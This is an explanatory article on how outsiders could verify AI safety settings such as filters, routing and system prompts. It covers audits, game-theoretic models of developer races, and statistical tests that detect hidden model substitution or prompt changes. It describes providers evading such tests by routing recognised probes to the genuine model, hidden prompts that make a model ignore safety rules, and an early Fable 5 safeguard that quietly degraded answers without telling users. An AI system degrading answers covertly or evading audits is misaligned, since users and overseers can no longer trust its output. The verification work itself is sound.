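# How outsiders could verify the safety settings of AI systems

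## What a safety setting is and what it means to check one

An AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of a trained model and the software around it, and the company that runs the system decides how both behave. A *safety setting* is an adjustable choice about an AI system where one direction is safer and the other is more capable, faster or cheaper. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, often call such a choice a dial. Customers, regulators and rival developers usually know a company's settings only from what it publishes. Checking them independently is a technical problem and also a political one, because a company that accepts a slower, less capable or more expensive system for the sake of safety wants to know that its rivals are doing the same.

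Four examples that alignment researchers were discussing in 2021 show the range of safety settings. The first is how long a developer tests a model before release. Longer testing catches more problems but uses staff, money and computing power that could have gone into the next model. (Some testing is worth doing even apart from safety, because understanding a model helps a team build a better one. The trade-off begins with testing beyond that.) The second is whether a person must understand and approve the system's plan before it acts, which slows the system down. The third is which resources the system gets. Internet access, money and extra computers let it do more, but they also let a malfunction do more damage before anyone stops it. The fourth is how strictly the system must follow laws and social norms. A very cautious system avoids more bad actions but also passes up some unusual good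 ones.

Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for what a developer gives up by choosing the safer setting. The tax is zero if the safe version is as good as the unsafe one, and infinite if nobody knows how to build a safe version. Most settings fall somewhere in between, and companies will accept a small tax more readily than a large one.

### The settings of a system in use

The 2021 examples were about advanced AI in general. A commercial system in 2026 has a longer and more specific list of settings.

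| Setting | What it controls | Safer choice, and its price |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions the developer gives the model before any user speaks | Stricter instructions; more refusals of harmless requests |
| Input and output filters | Which requests and answers the software blocks, usually those with a risk score above some threshold | Lower threshold; more false alarms |
| Routing | Which of several models answers a request | A less capable model for risky requests; worse answers |
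| Tool access | Whether the model can browse the web, run code, send email or spend money | Fewer tools; fewer tasks it can finish |
| Memory | What the system keeps from one conversation to the next | Shorter memory, so that planted instructions do not carry over; users repeat themselves |
| Rate limits | How many requests a user can send in a given time | Lower limits; delays for heavy users as well as attackers |
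| Monitoring thresholds | How suspicious activity must look before the software alerts someone | Lower threshold; more staff time spent on innocent cases |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person's consent | More actions; slower work |

Filters are one kind of *guardrail*, which is software around a model that blocks or changes inputs, outputs or actions. A system's *configuration* is its model version and all the settings it runs under at a given moment.

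Developers rely on system prompts for safety. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its newest model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, changes to the system prompt of its own chat service largely fixed the problem. A business that builds a product on the same model writes its own system prompt, so it would not automatically get the fix. One setting can also be part of another. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers approval rules that customers write into the system prompt, so anyone who wanted to know when such a system asks for approval would have to read the prompt.

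### Claude Fable 5: one setting over six months

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Both have the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, but they differ in their safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users would be told each time.

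Even this one setting had several values at once. Anthropic's apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. For developers using the main programming interface, the default was to block the request and return a reason, but they could turn on automatic switching.

Anthropic also had to choose how sensitive to make the classifiers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers deliberately stop some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and then changed the classifiers repeatedly. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique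 in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. In August, however, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions over cybersecurity per session. The article also suggests that such settings come under commercial pressure. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Fable 5.2, which came out in November, is again the same model as its Mythos counterpart but has stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing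 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic offers the same weights with looser and stricter safeguards, which makes it unusually easy to measure the alignment tax, meaning the performance lost to safety measures. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 hard technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof. Mythos 5.1, which has the looser safeguards, scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened, although the benchmark contains no cybersecurity tasks. The gap of 5.1 points is a rough estimate, because each score has a standard error of about two points, which gives the gap a standard error of nearly three if the errors are independent.

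The same release suggests that it isn't always obvious which end of a dial is safer, because a strict filter's protection depends on what handles the requests it catches. In one of Anthropic's tests with a simulated attacker, 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came through the fallback model's answers rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 gave itself. As paddo concedes, these were hostile tasks on which the classifiers ought to fire, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. But Anthropic's broader assessment pointed in the same direction. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks came out slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

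### Where the evidence of a setting lies

Some safety settings are stored in a file, and anyone who can open the file can read them. Examples include the text of a system prompt, a filter's blocking threshold, the list of permitted tools and the name of the fallback model.

Other settings can be observed only while the software is running. Whether the filter examines every request, or which model wrote a particular answer, depends on what the software does as it runs, and a file can at most record what the developer intended.

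Some settings are human practices, such as how long testing lasted or whether the testers could delay a release. An outsider needs documents and witnesses to check these. Many settings leave evidence in more than one place. For example, when some actions require human approval, a file lists those actions, the running software has to stop them until a person approves them, and that person has to look at them before approving.

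*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of the leading AI companies, makes a similar division. It argues that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that an inspector who examines one component in isolation can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. On that view, even a perfect reading of the configuration file would leave much unknown.

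### Declared, effective, still in force

An invented example helps to keep the different questions about a setting apart. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a small firm's email and pays its bills. The company keeps a configuration record with four entries:

- system prompt: version 14
- filter: blocks above a risk score of 0.30
- web access: off
- human approval for payments: on

The filter gives every request a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more risk. At the current threshold, the filter blocks a request that scores 0.40, but it would let the same request through if the company raised the threshold to 0.50.

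The *declared setting* is what the developer says is in force. Here it can be read from the record, if the company shows the record to anyone. Companies often do not, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some of this secrecy is legitimate because details about safeguards can help people break them.

The *effective setting* is the one that governs the running system, and it can differ from the record without anyone lying. A second file might raise the threshold to 0.60 for large customers. The filter might let requests through when overloaded. Web access might be off in the browsing tool while a code-running tool can still reach the network. Approval for payments might be on, but the employee in charge might have written a script that approves everything.

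In one real case, the first version of Fable 5 had safeguards against people using it to develop rival frontier models, in addition to its visible switches to Opus 4.8. According to a passage of the system card that the programmer Willison (2026) published the day after the release, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, through methods such as modifying the user's prompt, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic had disclosed the setting in this 319-page document (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*), but a user who got a poor answer could not know whether the setting was the cause.

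AI researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and announced that these requests, too, would visibly go to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so developers need time to make it robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Developers may therefore have reasons other than deceit for settings that outsiders cannot observe.

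An inspector also needs to establish whether a setting is still in force. Suppose an inspector confirms all four entries of the invented record on a Monday, and on Thursday the company installs version 15 of the system prompt. The inspector's report is still accurate about Monday, but not about the current system. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes, which engineers call configuration drift, can make a correct audit finding misleading within days or weeks. For example, a June description of Fable 5's filters was out of date in July, and a July description was out of date in August. Someone with the right access can re-examine a system after a change. When Anthropic replaced its cyber classifier in June, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones.

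Whether the setting is any good is a separate question. Brundage and colleagues reserve *verification* for confirming that a specific claim is true, and use *evaluation* for measuring what a system or a company is like. An inspector can verify that the filter blocks at 0.30 without knowing how many dangerous requests score 0.20 and get through.

### Access, hashes and kinds of evidence

What an inspector can check depends on their access to the system. *Black-box access* lets them see only the system's answers, as any customer does. *White-box access* also lets them see its weights and internal workings. Neither shows the practices of the people behind the system. To check those, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff.

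A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. If the company publishes the hash of system prompt version 14 today, an inspector who receives the text next month can recompute the hash and check whether the text has changed. A match shows that the two texts are identical, but it doesn't show whether the running assistant uses that text.

Testing means giving a system inputs and observing what it does. An inspector could send the invented assistant a few hundred requests, ranging from innocent to alarming, and see where it starts blocking them. This would show only how the assistant handled those requests on that day.

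Auditing is broader. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor of the assistant would compare the configuration record with the software, read the log of changes and ask who approves the payments. Everyone else has to rely on the auditor's skill and honesty.

Proving is meant to reduce the need for that trust by using hardware or mathematics to produce evidence that a distant party can check. In *remote attestation*, a chip signs a statement about which code it is running. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a computer carried out a computation as claimed, without revealing anything else about it. Such evidence might establish that the assistant's software compared every risk score with 0.30 before letting a request through, but it could not establish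 that the person who approved a payment had read the invoice.

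## The case that checkable settings make cooperation possible

A developer keeps the gains from a looser setting, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong, so some developers will choose loose settings. The alignment researcher who set out this argument in 2021 did not assume that anyone is malicious. Some people are ambitious, competitive or simply optimistic. Others are desperate, like a founder whose company is about to fail or a parent whose child is dying of a disease that a stronger system might cure. If enough people control powerful systems, a few will choose unsafe settings, and sooner or later one of those systems will cause a catastrophe.

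Insurance could in principle correct this by charging reckless developers higher premiums. But insurers cannot price an unprecedented accident, and nobody can sue after an accident that kills everyone. High premiums might also drive research to countries that do not require insurance.

The researcher listed three things that could together keep developers at the safe end. The first is an alignment tax that is as low as possible. The second is self-interest, since even a selfish developer wants its own system to stay under control. The third is some mechanism for coordination, perhaps a law, which the researcher deliberately left for specialists in AI governance to work out.

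### Cost or enforcement

A critic replied that the blank was the important part. People who design laws and treaties want to stop selfish actors from undercutting one another on safety, so they look for settings they can force everyone to use. To know when to apply a sanction, they must be able to tell when somebody has stopped using the setting. The critic therefore thought a good safety setting was above all one whose breach is easy to detect. The critic considered the burden on the developer secondary, since selfish actors complain about any binding rule. The critic also disliked the word "tax", which opponents of a measure in American and British politics tend to use where supporters say "enforcement".

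The first researcher agreed that outsiders should be able to audit the setting and added this to the argument, but still thought that cost mattered. The law requires people to pay taxes, yet everyone expects better compliance with a tax of 0.1% than with one of 80%. Evaders have to hire lawyers, risk prison, move abroad or put up with bad publicity, which many people would do to save 80% but few would do to save 0.1%. Cost would stop mattering only if enforcement were perfect, which it hardly ever is. Enforcement would be especially hard for AI research, which people could do in a basement or a secret military base with some of the billions of graphics chips already scattered around the world.

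The critic accepted that burden and detectability are separate properties and that both matter, but added that heavy enforcement is itself a burden that people will try to escape. How strictly to enforce is therefore another choice with drawbacks at either extreme.

The remaining difference was one of emphasis, and the right emphasis probably depends on why a developer is acting safely. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, describes two kinds of case. A developer that cares about safety but is in a hurry will choose the measures that provide the most safety for their cost, so cheaper measures directly help. A developer that acts to placate a regulator, the public or its own staff will choose whatever placates them. Outsiders then have to consider what they can get the company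 to do, and whether they can understand and verify a measure may matter more than its cost. That supports the critic, but it also means that such a developer may put its effort into whatever outsiders can check, whether or not it reduces the risk.

### Verifiable claims

The hope that checking could help rivals restrain one another is older than the exchange about dials. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) started from a common complaint that AI companies had published many ethical principles, but the principles bound nobody and outsiders could not tell whether a company followed them. Its 59 authors, from AI companies, universities and think tanks, wanted developers to make *verifiable claims* instead, meaning statements that are precise enough to be shown false and for which someone can produce evidence. "Our filter blocks every request with a risk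 score above 0.30" would qualify, but "We act in society's interests" is too vague.

One aim of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* was to let developers check whether their competitors were following best practice or cutting corners to get ahead. A developer that cannot find out has a reason to cut corners itself, and the paper warned that this could start or worsen a race to the bottom. It compared the problem to arms control, where a state that cannot observe its rivals may assume they are cheating and cheat too. Its ten recommendations ranged from outside auditing to more secure chips. A footnote conceded that verification would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments and standards bodies would still have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

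Three of the authors had worked out the underlying reasoning a year earlier. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described careful development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better if all were careful, but each expects to gain by hurrying. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

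- each company is confident that the others will cooperate
- the gain from cooperating together is large
- the loss from cooperating alone is small
- the gain from exploiting a cooperative rival is small
- the loss when nobody cooperates is large

Verification mainly affects the first of these. A company that can show what it does gives its rivals reason to trust it, and their response can give it reason to trust them. The same feedback can also work in reverse, with each visible loss of trust producing more distrust.

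### Strict or loose

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how far confidence alone can support cooperation. Two developers each choose a strict or a loose safety setting, and the table shows what one of them earns for each combination of choices.

| This developer's choice | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 0 |
| Loose | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival is strict. A strict setting then earns 4*q* on average, and a loose one earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Strict is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* is at least 2/3.

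Both developers most prefer the outcome in which both choose strict settings, but they can miss it because they don't know enough about each other, even if neither is greedy. If each thinks there is a one-half chance that the other will choose strict settings, the expected payoff is 2 for strict settings and 2.5 for loose ones. Both then choose loose settings and get 2 each instead of 4.

An inspector could solve the problem without any power to punish, and the test need not be very good. Suppose a developer thinks a rival is equally likely to be strict or loose, and the test passes every strict rival and half of the loose ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 strict and 25 loose ones would pass, so a pass raises the chance that the rival is strict from 1/2 to 50/75, which is the 2/3 required.

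If the 3 in the table becomes 5, a loose developer does very well against a strict rival. Loose then earns 2 + 3*q*, which strict could match only if *q* were 2, an impossible value for a probability. Even a developer certain that its rival is strict prefers 5 to 4. Verification alone would only confirm that the rival can be exploited, so cooperation also needs a penalty. If a regulator always fined loose developers 1, a developer certain that its rival was strict would be indifferent between the settings. A fine of more than 2 would make strict the better choice whatever the rival did.

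Game theorists call the first version a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma, and much of the argument about AI races is about which one the companies are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, see a prisoner's dilemma. The paper disputes that view, partly because racing brings its own dangers and makes opponents more likely to race. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the answer depends on the level of danger. In its model of two firms, better technology raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. When the risk is low relative to profits, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

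Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such remarks are easy to make. An executive in a prisoner's dilemma could also sincerely prefer a joint pause, since joint restraint is better than joint laxity in both versions of the game (4 against 2).

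Companies also deal with each other repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that the threat of retaliation lowers the value of exploiting a rival today, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. With the payoff of 5, a developer that loosens its setting gains 1 in every round until the rival notices. If the rival then loosens its own setting for good, the first developer loses 2 in every round after that. The threat works only if the rival notices the change, and it works better the sooner the rival notices.

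### How good the checking has to be

The quality of the checking matters more when cooperation needs a penalty. In a second illustration, a developer that secretly loosens a setting gains *g*. An inspector catches it with probability *p* (the *power* of the test), and it then incurs a penalty *F*. The inspector also wrongly flags an honest developer with probability *f* (the *false-alarm rate*), and that developer incurs the same penalty.

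Cheating is worth *g* − *pF* on average, and honesty is worth −*fF*. A developer that cares only about this sum will comply when

(*p* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g*.

| Case | *g* | *F* | *f* | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Half the gain from cheating | 5 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Double the penalty | 10 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| More false alarms | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

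At the starting point, the inspector needs to catch only three cheats in ten. The gain from cheating is largely the alignment tax that the developer escapes. The second row therefore supports the argument for low taxes, because a much weaker test is enough when the tax is halved. Doubling the penalty reduces the power needed by the same amount, but it is worse for honest developers because their expected loss from false alarms rises from 2 to 4, while a lower tax leaves it at 2. The burden of enforcement that the critic warned about falls here on developers who have done nothing wrong, and if it is heavy enough, they may refuse to take part.

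The formula also sets limits that an inspector cannot overcome with more effort. With a penalty of 40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, even a test that catches every dishonest developer deters cheating only for gains of up to 38. A developer facing the equivalent of an 80% tax might well gain more than that by cheating. If a test flags honest and dishonest developers equally often, no penalty makes it useful. The power of real tests has to be measured, and it differs between settings.

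The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract, a withdrawn licence or a rival's retaliation, but somebody has to be able to impose it. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation. Observers generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. This difference is consistent with the formula, but two industries are a small sample.

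### When visibility fails or backfires

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as when a company uses a new model internally before releasing it. When the danger is low, the firms race however short the delay, because racing pays better. When it is high, joint restraint can survive any delay. In between, restraint can survive only if the delay is short enough, since a long delay lets a firm that cheats build up a lead before its rival reacts. Both firms may still race whatever the delay, so quick detection allows restraint without guaranteeing it. The model covers development speed rather than settings such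 as filter thresholds, but the point about delay should carry over to any setting that a company can loosen quietly.

Some increases in visibility can even make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop cannot start again, and each is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. When trust is low, they always race. When trust is moderate, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news of a rival's decision can at first eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Speeding up the news further brings that outcome back. A developer that expects to hear promptly when a rival tightens its filters might be tempted to wait in the same way.

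An inspection can also lead a developer to loosen its settings. In the stag hunt above, a developer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to be strict will choose strict. If an inspector then reveals that the rival is loose, the developer's best reply is to go loose too and earn 2 instead of 0. The inspection thus raises the number of loose systems from one to two.

People seem to behave somewhat like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played rival companies in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe moves might lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could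 see each other's previous moves, and they were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

The researchers found this pattern in exploratory analysis after both of their preregistered predictions had failed, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect. Everyone in the experiment could see their rival's moves, so it offers no comparison with a race in which moves are hidden. Imitation could also encourage safety, since players tended to switch to safe moves after their opponent had played safe. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency and monitoring, along with credible commitments to safe development.

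Visibility can also help rivals cooperate on the wrong things. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes experiments with simple programs that play games on someone's behalf and have partial information about each other's code. More transparency led to more cooperation, which the paper also calls collusion. Companies that can watch each other's settings closely enough to keep them strict might also coordinate on prices or the pace of new products. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues warned that collaboration between competing AI companies can raise antitrust problems even when its purpose is verification, and that American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for restricting competition. In one case, engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already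 decided in favour of competition. Courts judge many other arrangements case by case, so a joint inspection scheme is not necessarily unlawful, but its designers would need to keep commercial information out of it.

A company's safety measures may also reveal how advanced it is. A strict biology filter suggests that the model has some dangerous knowledge of biology. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a related case, in which a laboratory publishes proof that its system has a dangerous capability. Defenders can then prepare, but a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often. In the paper's worked example, which uses invented numbers, 18% of advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61%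 of the warnings. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. With a larger reward for publishing, however, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings do more harm than good.

It matters which facts become public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes publishing a laboratory's findings from monitoring how much computing power it uses for safety, since monitoring makes no finding public. Ding adds a confidential channel through which laboratories can warn defenders without the rival's knowledge. With this channel, the rival in the worked example speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

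Safety settings could not stay entirely confidential, because a developer deciding whether to remain strict has to know something about its rivals' settings. But the developer may not need to see the thresholds or test results. If the companies trusted an inspector, the inspector could examine those in private and tell the other companies only whether each developer had kept to its declared settings.

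## The case for testing from outside

Anyone with an account can test an AI system by sending it requests and studying the answers, whereas an inspector who examines a company's settings in private needs the company's permission. A journalist or a rival can run such a test and repeat it later. The developer doesn't choose the testers and may not know that a test is under way. Several groups can also test the same service and compare results, so nobody has to trust a single auditor.

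On this view, developers should publish their settings and outsiders should test whether the services behave accordingly. Outside testing could also help honest companies, because their effective settings can change without their knowledge. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with modified system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. That year, infrastructure faults also degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude for weeks before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at the worst point.

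### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for Claude, which lets outsiders follow some changes. For example, Willison could see that the prompt for Fable 5.1 had a new paragraph telling the model not to give guidance on making or distributing illegal drugs. But the published text is incomplete. When Willison discussed the rules on ending conversations with Claude, the model replied that they belonged to a separate layer of instructions. It said that other blocks in that layer covered features such as memory, web search and file creation, and that it received different blocks depending on what was switched on for the session. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but Willison took this one as evidence that crucial parts of the prompt remained unpublished.

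System cards describe safeguards and report test results, but they are long, so users can easily miss a disclosure such as the one about Fable 5's limits on AI research. Those limits were once hidden, but the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that users now get a notice whether the model refuses a request or passes it on. An outsider can therefore test this setting by sending a batch of requests and counting the notices.

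Anthropic's figures for Fable 5's filters measure outcomes, such as interventions in fewer than 5% of sessions. Nobody can work out a filter's threshold from a figure like that, because the intervention rate also depends on what people ask.

### How a test reaches a verdict

An outside test could work as follows for the hypothetical assistant that pays a firm's bills. The assistant's declared filter threshold is 0.30. Suppose the company also reports that the filter blocks 95% of a particular kind of dangerous request at that threshold, and 90% at a looser threshold of 0.50. A tester writes 150 new requests of that kind and sends them to the assistant.

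The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the service runs as declared. It needs a *reference*, which describes what the tester should see if that assumption is true, here the published rate of 95%. The tester also chooses a *statistic*, a number that summarises the evidence, here the number of requests that get through. On average, 7.5 of the 150 would get through the declared filter and 15 through the looser one. Before looking at the results, the tester sets a threshold for the statistic, called a cut-off here to distinguish it from the filter's own threshold.

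If the tester flags the company when 13 or more requests get through, an honest company has just under a 4% chance of a false alarm, and the test catches the looser filter about 75% of the time. With a cut-off of 12, those figures rise to about 7% and 83%. Testers commonly aim for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, which lies between these two results, so about 150 probes are enough, though a test with 80% power would still miss one loose filter in five.

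The number of probes needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. The tester would need a little over 20 probes if the looser filter blocked only 80% of the requests, but about 540 if it blocked 92.5%.

Most published tests compare texts rather than counts of blocked requests, because researchers developed them to catch companies that resell access to other developers' models and secretly substitute a cheaper one to save money. These tests still matter for safety settings, since the model version is part of a system's configuration and routing between models is also a setting.

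In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether commercial services were running Meta's Llama models as Meta had released them. Llama models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves. Their statistic counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same *token* (a word or part of a word). If the service runs the same model as the reference, its answers should match the reference answers about as often as two answers from the same source match each other. A shortfall suggests that the models differ. To set the cut-off for this shortfall, the tester can shuffle the two sets of answers together many times and see how large a shortfall arises by chance.

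With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, this test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as *quantization* (storing the weights less precisely to save computation). In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test could also detect a small amount of extra training on computer code, even though its prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore notice a change without knowing where to look.

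However, a dishonest provider could easily recognise repeated prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore designed a test that uses ordinary conversation and sends each prompt only once. For each of 100 prompts, the tester collects one answer from the service and 100 from a reference copy of the model. At each step in an answer, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of its actual tokens. The tester then finds where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). If both sets of answers come from the same model, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its positions over many prompts should spread evenly. The tester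 measures how uneven they are and flags the service if chance alone would produce that much unevenness less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every possible share of altered answers, from none to all, so the best possible score is close to 1. The test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 against hidden system prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Against mild (8-bit) quantization, it scored at most 0.13 on ordinary conversation and 0.25 on mathematics problems. For an inspector of safety settings, this is better than the reverse, because the hidden prompts are far more dangerous than mild quantization.

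In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tried several ways of defeating outside tests. Asking a model its name did not reveal its size or precision, and a system prompt could make it give a false name. Standard examinations could not reliably separate a model from its quantized version: on one, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known examination questions and send only those to the genuine model. The simplest comparison, checking a service's answers against those of a local copy, failed too. Even with the randomness in token selection switched off, commercial services never reproduced the local answers exactly, probably because of hardware and software differences. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-based method was reliable against a determined provider and suggested trusted hardware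 as a stronger alternative.

### Detecting a hidden system prompt

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, showed how sensitive text comparisons are to system prompts. They took five open-weight models and changed only the system prompt, using a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They compared each version with the same model running without a system prompt. In these 15 comparisons, the test from Gao and colleagues found a difference in 10 and the rank-based test in 8.

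Wang and colleagues count these results as false alarms, because the model never changed and a tester might accuse an honest provider of substituting another model. But an inspector of settings would count them as successes, because the tests detected a real change in the system prompt.

Wang and colleagues' own test gives the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar applications, and records which one it chooses. Such preferences come mostly from training, and a new system prompt changed the verdict in only one of the 15 comparisons. A tester could also compare the service's texts with the reference. If the texts differ but the tool choices match, a changed prompt is a more likely explanation than a changed model.

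A simpler check uses billing data. Many services report how many input tokens they processed, so a tester can subtract the number in the original message to find how many were added. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many hosts. At 44% of them, the count differed from what the model's official template would produce, in some cases because the host had inserted a system prompt. One endpoint added about 25 tokens. The difference shows the length of the hidden text but not its content, and a dishonest host could misreport the count.

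To check whether a service uses a particular system prompt, a tester can run the same model with that prompt and compare its answers with the service's. With Claude, for example, a tester could give the model all of the app's instructions through the programming interface and compare its answers with those in the app. The tester needs the whole prompt, because if some blocks were missing, the answers might differ even though the published part was accurate.

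How well such a comparison works also depends on the model and the prompt. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose from short lists, for example of letters, numbers or colours, because each model has its own persistent preferences. Their test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares how often the model gives each answer with how often a trusted copy does. They applied up to 26 configuration changes to four models without replacing the models themselves. GPT-6 Sol failed all its audits after every large change, such as a new persona or an instruction to prefer the last option. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed all its audits after most large changes but passed all of them after some others. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of its audits. A pass is therefore weak evidence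 that nobody has changed the prompt, unless the tester has already measured how the test responds to that kind of change.

### Many honest ways to run one model

Tests that respond to small changes can wrongly flag honest services, because those services differ from one another. Companies that host the same open-weight model choose different system prompts and *temperatures*, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and they may also penalize repetition. They usually don't document these choices, so no single reference describes every honest service. The null hypothesis that a service runs the claimed model is then *composite*, meaning that it covers many acceptable configurations.

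*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this situation, designed to detect a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. To distinguish substitution from honest settings, the test uses differences in how the answers change. An honest choice of temperature or penalty tends to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that look odd for the claimed model.

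The test first scores each answer by its *surprisal*, which is high when the claimed model assigns a low probability to the answer's tokens. The surprisal of one token is −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1/100 has a surprisal of about 4.6. Some surprisal is normal, so the method subtracts the amount expected from the claimed model itself and divides by the standard deviation:

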